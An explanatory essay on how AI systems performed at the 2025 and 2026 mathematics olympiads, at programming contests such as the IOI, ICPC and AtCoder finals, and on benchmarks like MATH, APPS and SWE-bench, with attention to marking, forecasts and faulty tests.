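AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. In problem 5, a snail must cross a large board with hidden monsters on it, and the task is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. The answer is three. Understanding why takes very little background knowledge, but a solver has to come up with the right strategy, and Epoch AI saw no way to reach a solution by routine work. Epoch AI gave the problem to o4-mini-high, one of OpenAI's models at the time, 100 times, and the model never solved it.

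### 2025: five problems in prose

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its experimental model had scored 35 points. Google DeepMind then announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both models worked within the time limit, wrote their solutions in prose and solved every problem except number 6. They no longer needed the problems translated into a formal language, as had been necessary a year earlier. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs.

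About 10 percent of the human contestants won gold (Dawn, 2025). Of these gold medalists, 46 had the same score as the models, so only a couple of dozen people did better, including five with full marks.

Olympiad coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs. Google quoted the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, in its announcement, confirming the 35 points and calling the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI arranged its own marking, in which three former olympiad medallists judged each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

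*IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of the contest, objects to the phrase "officially graded". It calls such claims misrepresentations at best, because asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is very different from submitting them through channels that all of the olympiad's officials have endorsed. Dolinar's statement makes this objection hard to sustain for DeepMind's score. But according to The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, he also said that the olympiad could not validate the companies' methods. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* adds that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the models used or whether people had helped them. The marks were therefore good evidence that the proofs were correct, but the only evidence of how the models had produced them was the companies' own account.

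DeepMind and OpenAI also quarreled over the timing of their announcements. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because the olympiad's board asked AI companies to hold off until independent experts had verified the results and the students had been recognized. According to Willison, OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his company had spoken to a board member before announcing.

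OpenAI published its model's proofs. They are oddly terse, with phrases such as "So cannot", but the reasoning is easy enough to compare with a human's. Problem 3 is about whole numbers and divisibility, and the obvious first step is to substitute particular numbers into the given condition. Prime numbers are the useful ones to try, and the rest follows fairly directly. Both companies' models solved it this way, as human solvers do.

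The models had more trouble with problem 1, the easiest on the paper for people. The solver must cover a triangular array of points with straight lines. A person can see that with four or more lines, one must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the three-line case needs working out. Evan Chen, the United States coach, makes this reduction in one sentence, while both models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suggests that language models lack the spatial intuition to see the smaller triangle and have to prove its existence symbolically.

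Problem 6 asks how few rectangular tiles can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and every column. Leaving a diagonal bare takes 4,048 tiles, but a better pattern takes 2,112. A solver has to invent that pattern and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, which requires a long argument and general facts about all possible arrangements. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's model recognised that it had no correct answer, which would be a useful ability if true.

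### 2026: perfect scores in Shanghai

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had solved all six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Huawei's system is called Celia. Xiaohongshu, a social-media company known in English as RedNote, used its model dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports that two of the seven were on the United States team.

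The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and had to return their solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules prohibited any human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that, according to RedNote, nobody could give hints, edit an answer or choose among several solutions the system had produced. The last rule matters because a person who picks the one good proof out of ten has helped solve the problem.

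RedNote says the olympiad's organisers marked its model's proofs. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says the same of both companies, but in its quoted statement Huawei praises Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" without saying who marked its work. Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026) calls RedNote's model only the second system to reach an official gold-level result, after Gemini Deep Think, which appears to exclude Huawei's. In 2025 Google could quote the olympiad's president by name, whereas the 2026 press reports rely on the companies' own accounts. RedNote's claim is probably true, because it is specific and the organisers could easily deny it, but Huawei's is less certain.

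Four more perfect scores came from a private test. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. These scores are the least reliable of the six, because Anthropic's own model was among those tested and because language models can miss gaps in a proof that an experienced marker would catch.

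| Year | System | Score | Who marked it | Who confirmed the marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Olympiad coordinators | The olympiad's president, quoted by Google |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists | OpenAI |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Olympiad organisers | RedNote |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Olympiad organisers, according to Jurnalul | No named official |
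| 2026 | Four models in Das's test | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude | Das |

Less is known about how the 2026 systems work. RedNote told China Daily that its model used an agent-based reasoning system to produce proofs, which usually means that a program runs the model many times and feeds its output back to it. The model was also surprisingly small. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of a family of three. 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) reports that on 14 August RedNote released a version from the same series for anyone to download, with 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The release came about a month too late for the IMO Grand Challenge.

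Some models still fell well short of gold. In Cline's own test on the 2026 problems, Alibaba's small Qwen 3.6 model scored 16 points, the same as the median human contestant, and the larger GLM 5.2 scored 21. Cline's main claim is that a DeepSeek model reached gold for 12 cents. If the vendor's own figure is right, a high score no longer required a huge budget.

### Was the 2025 gold a narrow win?

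Epoch AI made its case before anyone knew the 2025 results. Its preview listed what different outcomes would mean:

- No improvement was entirely possible, with AlphaProof solving two to four problems and general language models one or two.
- A gold medal for AlphaProof might mean nothing, if none of the problems needed much creativity and it could grind them out.
- A silver or gold medal for a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, which had been a weakness. Training had relied heavily on problems with short answers that a computer can check.
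- Evidence of creative problem-solving would be the most interesting result, and the only way to detect it would be to read the solutions.

The preview gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two language models then solved problem 3. Under a literal reading of the forecast, this was very surprising, but Epoch AI's next article on the subject called the medals uninformative.

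Epoch AI had a good reason for this apparent change of standard. Problem 3 is normally one of the hard ones, but in 2025 it wasn't. Evan Chen rated its difficulty at only 25, against 40 for the problem that AlphaProof solved in 2024 and 35 for the one about the snail. Google had announced in May 2025 that Deep Think could solve a problem rated 30 from that year's United States olympiad. The five problems solved in July were therefore all easier than one a language model had already solved, and the sixth was far harder than any that an AI had solved. The exam had no problem of intermediate difficulty that could show whether the models had improved.

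*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that models already available to the public scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in at least one of four tries and came fairly close on two other problems. Epoch AI concluded that ordinary models already had much of what gold required.

The best reply, which Epoch AI accepts, is that the results show reliability. Each experimental model submitted one solution per problem, and all five were complete. A model that could solve each of these problems 70% of the time would get all five right only about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), and two such models would both do so less than 3% of the time. To be likely to solve all five, a model has to succeed on each problem about nine times in ten. Going from sometimes solving such problems to solving them that reliably is real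 progress. It is especially interesting for prose proofs, because without an automatic checker the models had to be good at judging their own arguments.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the proofs "genuinely creative" in a post that Willison quotes. Epoch AI's more detailed analysis of the same proofs is less flattering. It found that the models followed the standard human approach on problems 3, 4 and 5, worked laboriously through the geometry of problem 2, and used algebra to make up for poor spatial sense on problem 1. Epoch AI's assessment of these five problems is more convincing, partly because Bubeck was describing his own company's model.

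OpenAI also claimed that its approach was general. Alexander Wei, who announced the result, said the company had not used a narrow method built for the task (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Brown added that nobody had trained the model specifically for the olympiad, and contrasted it with earlier systems for games such as Go and poker. If they are right, the medal is stronger evidence about other kinds of reasoning than AlphaProof's silver was. Outsiders couldn't inspect the training, but a separate group also reported reaching gold level with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it check and revise its own proofs, without extra training. That report makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, though Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified the result.

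The 2026 results weaken the argument about difficulty. By Cline's figures, the median contestant scored zero on both problem 3 and problem 6, so the exam had the usual two hard problems, and the low gold cutoff suggests that it was harder for people than the 2025 exam. A system with 42 points must have solved both problems. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that had given about an 80% chance in January that an AI would solve the hardest problem, counted that milestone as decisively achieved. The results don't settle Epoch AI's deeper concern about creativity, because a score of 42 could include a tedious proof of a hard problem, like the one that earned AlphaProof seven points in 2024.

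### Time, tools and discarded attempts

In July 2025, in posts on Mastodon, Terence Tao asked readers to imagine a human olympiad team whose leader changes the rules. The leader gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, and lets them use calculators, the internet and each other's help. The leader then submits only the best of their attempts, or quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who would not have earned bronze under the normal rules might get gold this way. Tao argued that nobody should compare scores, between two AI systems or between an AI and a person, without knowing which of these changes applied.

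The time limit is probably the least important contest condition. Epoch AI was unconcerned that AlphaProof took days in 2024, since it thought the interesting question was whether a machine could solve the problems at all, and engineers can usually make a working system faster. The language models of 2025 met the time limit, though they were a different kind of system. A limit of four and a half hours is also less restrictive for a company that can run thousands of chips at once.

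Selection among attempts matters more and is harder to see from outside. When MathArena tested public models, it had each model write 32 proofs of a problem and compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. MathArena's researchers thought this raised scores considerably. The method is legitimate because the model does all the choosing and could do the same on a problem that nobody has solved. A person choosing among the 32 would add their own knowledge of what a correct proof looks like. According to RedNote, the 2026 rules bar human selection but allow the knockout. Neither Chinese company has published the number of attempts or the computing power behind its score, as Asharq Al-Awsat notes, so nobody can say how their efficiency compares with that of a student who writes one solution.

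Companies also choose which contest results to publish. Epoch AI found it surprising that Google had published no AlphaProof results on the Putnam in the year after its olympiad silver. Google may have lost interest in the system or had nothing impressive to announce. DeepSeek's Putnam score is not a substitute, because it came from problems that were already public. The announced olympiad scores are selective too, so they show what the best systems achieved but not how often such attempts fail.

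### Short proofs and open questions

A fresh contest with independent marking provides evidence that few other tests can, because the problems are new and a model cannot have memorised the solutions. A model may still recognise an obscure theorem that the organisers never expected contestants to know. Several models connected a problem from the 2025 United States olympiad to Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic, but this didn't help them enough to solve the problem. By 2025, the results had established that language models could write correct, complete proofs for moderately hard problems. If RedNote's account is right, by 2026 they could do so for every problem on a paper, matching the best students in the world.

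The comparison with professional mathematicians is indirect, because none of them took the exam. If problems 3 and 6 are sometimes very difficult for professionals, many would presumably fail to get full marks in nine hours. That somewhat supports Steinhardt's forecast that a model would beat most professionals at proving well-posed theorems. But solving olympiad problems is a separate skill, which a good professor may have stopped practising decades ago, and the theorems in journals usually rest on definitions and earlier results that take a specialist months to learn.

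Contestants also know that every olympiad problem has a solution that a well-prepared teenager can find and write down within a few hours using school-level methods. So a solver can abandon an approach as soon as it gets long or needs advanced theory, and never has to wonder whether the statement is false. A mathematician working on an open problem may spend months on an approach without knowing whether any proof exists. Generating and comparing dozens of short attempts also gives a model less of an advantage when a single attempt may run to fifty pages.

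Asharq Al-Awsat's article on the perfect scores also mentions a test of models on 25 unpublished research problems from about the same time. Every model scored below 10%. The article doesn't name the models, so they may have been weaker than the ones that scored 42 in Shanghai.

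## Programming contests: from the median competitor to first place

In 2022, AlphaCode finished near the middle of the field in simulated Codeforces contests. In 2026, an OpenAI system competed in Tokyo against twelve of the world's best contest programmers and solved two problems that none of them solved. Programming contests are simpler to mark than the mathematics olympiad because a computer runs every answer, so nobody has to decide whether an argument is complete.

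### Hidden tests, limits and penalties

The hidden tests in a programming contest include very large inputs and awkward cases that the organisers designed to catch common mistakes. Programs must also stay within time and memory limits, often a couple of seconds and a few hundred megabytes.

The limits rule out the obvious solutions. Suppose the task is to find the two closest numbers in a list of 200,000. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons, which is too slow. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes only a few million. The trick in a real contest problem is much harder to see. Finding it is usually most of the work, and the finished program may be short.

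Contests differ in how much a competitor can learn from a failed attempt, which matters a lot for AI systems. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students work alone on six problems over two days. Each problem's 100 points are divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a correct but slow program still earns something. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The ICPC gives no partial credit, so a program must pass every hidden test to count. Total time breaks ties, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes these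 rules and reports how researchers at the chip company NVIDIA tested language models on both contests' problems.

### Codeforces ratings from 392 to 2724

Codeforces uses a version of the Elo system from chess. If two competitors have ratings *A* and *B*, the first has an estimated chance of 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) of finishing ahead of the second. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A competitor's expected place is one plus the sum of everyone else's chances of finishing ahead of them. Codeforces raises the ratings of people who finish higher than expected and lowers the ratings of those who finish lower.

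Researchers rate a program that never entered a contest by running it on problems from past contests, working out what place it would have taken, and finding the rating at which a competitor would be expected to finish in that place. The program's percentile is the share of users with lower ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of users with a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 392 | Under 5% |
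| AlphaCode (2022) | 1238 | 72% |
| o1 (2024) | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for contests (2024) | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 (2025) | 2724 | 99.8% |

The last three figures come from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. All five figures come from replays, not live entries. AlphaCode could make ten submissions per problem. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, used a stronger model and a learned method for ranking candidate programs. DeepMind estimated in late 2023 that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contest entrants.

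Percentiles make the later progress look smaller than it was. The specialised o1-ioi and the general-purpose o3 are less than two percentile points apart, but the gap of 510 rating points means o3 should finish ahead about 95% of the time. Against AlphaCode, o3 would be favoured by about 5,000 to one.

A replay is weaker evidence than a live entry because solutions may have appeared online before the model's training ended. Researchers also have to assume how long the program would have taken, since faster solutions earn more points on Codeforces. Ratings become less informative at the top because they couldn't measure how far ahead a program was if it always finished first.

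### LiveCodeBench Pro

Four months after OpenAI published o3's rating, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, with new ones added regularly to reduce the chance that models had already seen the answers. Without outside tools and with one attempt per problem, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Olympiad medallists who read the failed programs found that models were good at implementing known techniques but worse at finding the key observation and handling many separate cases, and that they often confidently justified wrong answers.

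This is consistent with o3's rating, because few human entrants solve the hardest problems either. A competitor can reach a very high percentile by reliably solving the rest. The rating is evidence that o3 was better than almost all Codeforces users, while LiveCodeBench Pro tested models on problems that separate the top few competitors from everyone else.

By September 2026, Ficek and colleagues had reported much higher scores on the same benchmark. GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. NVIDIA's small Nemotron-3-Nano went from 17.6% to 71.6% after extra training on contest problems. These scores are averages over all difficulties, so we can't tell from them how many hard problems the models solved. Ficek and colleagues removed the benchmark's problems from their own training data, but they couldn't do the same for GLM 5.2. Live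 finals are better evidence because their problems are new and many are very hard.

### The informatics olympiad, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, and a procedure designed by OpenAI's engineers chose which to submit. The system scored 213 points out of 600, at the 49th percentile and just short of a bronze medal. El-Kishky and colleagues found that it would have scored 362, enough for gold, with 10,000 submissions per problem. The candidates therefore included many correct programs that the selection procedure failed to choose.

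OpenAI ran a later model, o3, on the 2024 problems after the contest, with only 1,000 candidates per problem and a much simpler method of choosing which to submit. It scored 396 points within the 50-submission limit, again enough for gold. To check its work, o3 sometimes wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct and compared the two programs' outputs, a step engineers had not built in. This result deserves less weight than a live one because the test came after the contest and this version of o3 had more recent training data than the one rated 2724.

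The following summer, an OpenAI system scored at gold-medal level in the live 2025 IOI, and an OpenAI researcher said that only five of the 330 human contestants had done better, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI's systems had gone from the 49th percentile to the 98th in a year.

In August 2026, NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 points on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems. This was above both the gold cutoff of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms Xu's top score and says the contest drew nearly 400 contestants. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that beat the top human on an IOI problem set.

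NVIDIA's system worked in five rounds on each problem:

- In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs. Software grouped similar programs together and submitted one from each of ten groups, so that the submissions tried different ideas.
- The judge returned a score for each subtask. The model received the best scores so far, along with three earlier programs, before it wrote the next 200.
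- In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs. It also wrote its own test inputs and a scoring script, ran every program on those inputs, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

The model wrote up to 1,800 programs for each problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest, running on up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors. To produce more programs, the team ran it at reduced numerical precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

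The result is somewhat less secure than an official win. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, and says it had the same submission platform, time limits and ban on internet access as the students. But the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Five later runs of a simpler version scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The average is well above Xu's score, but at least one run would have finished behind him. NVIDIA plans to release the model and the code for running it, which would let outsiders check the result.

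Ficek and colleagues describe this as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources. The 760 processors matter most when judging whether an AI system is cheaper than a human programmer.

### The ICPC World Finals

At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Both AI systems solved problem C, which none of the 139 university teams solved, according to 안's report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that Gemini's total time of 677 minutes would have placed it second among the teams. This total adds up the time taken on each problem, so it is longer than the contest.

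This result has more support from the organisers than NVIDIA's. OpenAI said that its system had the same problem PDF and five-hour limit as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Its programs went straight to an official ICPC judge, who evaluated them alongside the human entries. The ICPC's executive director, Bill Poucher, publicly congratulated Google on "gold-level results". OpenAI used several general reasoning models together. GPT-5, released the month before, produced 11 of the 12 solutions, and 11 was also the winning team's total.

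ICPC rules give less help than IOI rules to a system that improves by trial and error. When Ficek and colleagues ran their larger model on the 2025 ICPC problems, five rounds of feedback raised its average only from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6, because the judge reports only whether a program passed. On the 2025 IOI problems, where the judge returns a score for each subtask, the same method raised the model's average from 343.9 points to 502.0.

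There is no result from the 2026 World Finals yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists the event for 4–9 April 2027.

### Against the best adults

The IOI is for school students and the ICPC is for university students, so beating everyone at either is not the same as beating the best programmers alive. The AtCoder World Tour Finals are a closer test of that. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites twelve people with top results over the year to each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, as at the ICPC, programs must give exact answers.

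OpenAI's models were not good enough to take part in that division in 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI system without internet access solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release, and ran inside a small program that let it use extra computing power.

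The contest was harder than it looks from the score. The Chinese competitor jiangly solved problem A before the system did. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours, and E after nearly six hours and five wrong submissions. No one else solved C or E. Minaiev said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before, and that the team's models from six months earlier could not have solved most of the set.

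In 2023, Steinhardt had named models' tendency to get stuck as the main bottleneck. This system worked usefully on one problem for six hours, which is a large improvement, although a judge told it after each failed attempt that its program was still wrong. Przemysław Dębiak, a top Polish competitor known as Psyho, remarked that AI had got past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless.

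OpenAI sponsored the event and competed in an exhibition match outside the official competition. These arrangements call for some caution, but the human finalists were in the room and AtCoder's organisers accepted the outcome. The organisers gave OpenAI a "humanity surrenders" award for each division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

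### Optimisation contests without an exact answer

In AtCoder's heuristic division, the organisers set one large optimisation task, such as planning routes or schedules, for which nobody can compute the perfect answer in the time available. The judge gives each valid program a score instead of accepting it as finished, and competitors spend hours or days improving theirs.

A human, Dębiak, won in 2025 and wrote afterwards, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". OpenAI's model finished second. It worked on its own for ten hours under the same conditions as the finalists and led for much of the contest before Dębiak overtook it.

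The first AI win in an AtCoder heuristic contest came five months later, in an ordinary four-hour round rather than a final. On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, finished ahead of 804 human entrants. *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (CNews, 2026) describes the task as planning production in a factory where machines make other machines. The agent invented a way to value machines before they had started working, which the organisers had not anticipated. It ran on commercial models from OpenAI and Google and cost about $1,300. Despite this win, its overall record was equivalent to 66th place among active users, and it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier rounds.

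The 2026 final was much more one-sided. The organisers chose the task because they thought it would suit people. Competitors had to place mirrors, splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different brightness levels. They could change the parts at most 200 times, so they needed a design that could produce many levels with few changes. A human briefly took the lead on the second day, but OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score.

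That ratio depends on how AtCoder converts brightness errors into points, so it doesn't mean the system was seven times better. Dębiak gave a more useful estimate. He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

### Superhuman at contests

AI systems are now superhuman at contest programming in the strict sense of being better than the best individual human. The main evidence is the two AtCoder finals of 2026, one in each division. That is a small sample, and ALE-Agent's uneven record shows that a single win can be misleading. But the margins were large, and NVIDIA beat the top human at the IOI with a different model. People are unlikely to regain the lead.

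Steinhardt expected superhuman coding by 2030, so on this reading he was right about the ability, but his date was more than three years too late. He was forecasting a general language model, not a specialised system like AlphaCode. OpenAI says it did not train its entries specifically for each competition, and GPT-5's 11 solutions in Baku support that. NVIDIA's system fits his description less well, because the company trained it on solutions to contest problems. Ficek and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other kinds of programming.

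The systems also meet the looser reading, better than most professionals, on contest problems, but this does not show that they are better at those professionals' jobs. Contest organisers decide exactly what the program should do and write tests that catch almost any mistake before the contest starts. Programmers at work often have to do both themselves, and their tests may miss important faults.

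NVIDIA's results give some idea of how much the judge's feedback helps. On the 2025 IOI problems, its larger model was well short of the gold cutoff of 438.3 after one round of submissions, and passed it only after two more rounds of scores from the official tests. A company's own tests can provide some of this feedback, but someone has to write them and update them as the program changes.

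## Fixed benchmarks: forecast scores, actual scores and faulty tests

Contest organisers write new problems every year, which keeps the answers out of training data but makes scores hard to compare across years. A fixed benchmark uses the same problems each time, so anyone can measure how much better a new model does than the last one, and forecasters can predict a percentage and a date that others can check. But the problems circulate for years, so models may learn the answers in training, and a marking mistake distorts every score until someone finds it.

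### Steinhardt's contests on MATH

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, to estimate the best MATH score at the end of June in each of the next four years. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the forecasts were bold. If their trend continued, models would reach 80% in about 2028, which he called wild. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

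Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, about four times the forecast of 12.7% and outside the forecasters' 90% range. The timing exaggerates their error, because Google published the result on the day the question closed and the best earlier score was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been too high. Timing does not explain the error in the forecast for 2025. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024, nine months before the date for which the forecasters had expected 52%.

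Perhaps they hadn't tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid roughly $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best score in 2026. Samotsvety gave a score above 50.3% only about a one-in-four chance, even with four more years of progress.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023, with a median of 73%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gives crowd forecasts from about the same time of 74% for Metaculus and 64.1% for Hypermind. The result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had risen to 76.3% by closing, slightly further from the result. Steinhardt was also roughly right about the reasons. He had expected gains from bigger, better-trained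 models and from better step-by-step reasoning, although he forgot that bigger models are usually trained on more data.

The rules made a surprisingly large difference to the result. OpenAI's researchers had a better method of choosing among a model's answers, worth about ten more points, but they had trained it on data the rules did not allow. With those points, Metaculus' forecast would have been too low. Two months later, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running its own code. The benchmark's makers excluded such results too, because a short program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. So a forecaster in 2022 had to predict how good the models would be, which methods people would use and whether those methods would count.

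In June 2023, Steinhardt quoted a Metaculus forecast of 92% on MATH by 2025. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a Metaculus question with a deadline of 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8%. The forecast was 2.8 percentage points too low, which is very good for a year and a half ahead. One commenter in a forecasting discussion had ruled out a score above 90% without a calculator even by 2030, because it would need significant algorithmic improvements. The commenter may well have been right that such improvements were needed, because earlier models lacked o1's training in long reasoning.

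### APPS and a question open until 2081

APPS is a set of 10,000 programming problems from public practice and contest sites, at introductory, interview and competition level. When Steinhardt wrote about GPT2030, the best score he could cite was 25.5%, from a system called Parsel. The median forecast among Metaculus users was that a system would reach 80% in 2027.

That forecast has not resolved. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) concerns success on the first try and stays open until June 2081. The median date among its 140 participants was 5 April 2027, in the year Steinhardt had quoted. The question can still resolve if someone runs a current model on the old problems and publishes the score. A model that can win a world programming final would very probably pass, unless faults in the benchmark's tests lowered its score.

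Few companies have much reason to run that test now, because models have had years to learn the APPS problems. A score of 80% would be weaker evidence of skill than it would have been in 2023. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how StepFun, a Chinese AI company, tests its models on 53 problems from Codeforces contests held between September 2024 and February 2025. StepFun chose recent problems because researchers had stressed the need for fresh ones. It wrote its own test cases to resemble the hidden Codeforces ones and checked them against contestants' correct and failed programs.

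Questions about live contests are easier to settle because nobody has to go back and run an old test. Beck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024) resolved to "no" five days after the year ended, since Codeforces had already run its contests and published the winners.

Metaculus forecasts for the introductory APPS problems were too high for 2022 and too low for 2023. The median forecast for 2022 was 11.9%, and the result was 7.08%. For 2023, the median was 42.5% and the result was 54.5%. These results show that a score can hardly move one year and jump the next. Only about seven people took part in 2023, so the medians are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

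### How graders mark a SWE-bench task

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. Users of these projects report faults in public posts called issues, and developers propose fixes called pull requests. Each task comes from an accepted pull request that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. SWE-bench includes a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

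One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored the value set for `copy`, an option in one of its text-processing tools. The model receives this report and the old code, but not the developers' fix or their new tests. Its change has to pass every test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that already passed. Making the option work would be a reasonable solution.

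The developers of scikit-learn instead decided to retire the option, and their new test checked the exact wording of a warning shown to users. They had settled on that wording while discussing the fix, and there was nothing in the original report about a warning. A model that made the option work would therefore fail the task. To pass, a model would almost certainly have to know the developers' fix already.

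Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best score in October 2023, at 1.96%. It received the report and some files selected by a text search, and had to write the whole change in one attempt. Later systems can search the code, run it, read the error messages and try again, so some of the progress since then comes from better software around the models.

OpenAI used the scikit-learn task to explain why the benchmark needed correcting. In August 2024, it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 that 93 programmers had checked. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, against 16% on the original benchmark. The same model's score doubled because OpenAI had removed unfair tasks and, probably, some hard ones.

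### The 85% forecast and OpenAI's audit

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, appeared in April 2025, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 72%. It predicted that coding agents, which are models that work through a task with tools, would score 85% by the middle of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the scenario's writers check their own forecasts, gives the best actual score as 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That was a gain of about 2.5 points, compared with the predicted 13.

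The forecast did not specify whether a system could make several attempts at a task. A company can run a model many times and have it choose its best answer, which can raise the score. In May 2025, Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with one attempt and 80.2% when it chose from several. Both were below the forecast 85%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so 85% came at least six months late. A much looser reading would count a task as solved if any model had ever solved it. Epoch AI tried many models and found that 87% of the tasks met that standard. However, no single system could solve all of those tasks, and a programmer at work has no hidden tests to show which attempt succeeded.

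Other forecasters were also too optimistic. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about AI progress over the next year. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the score stopped near 81%. Some had argued that AI companies were working hard to raise this particular score, and others that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they leave the lower range. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and found the shortfall slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks explained the gap, because separate analyses suggested an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

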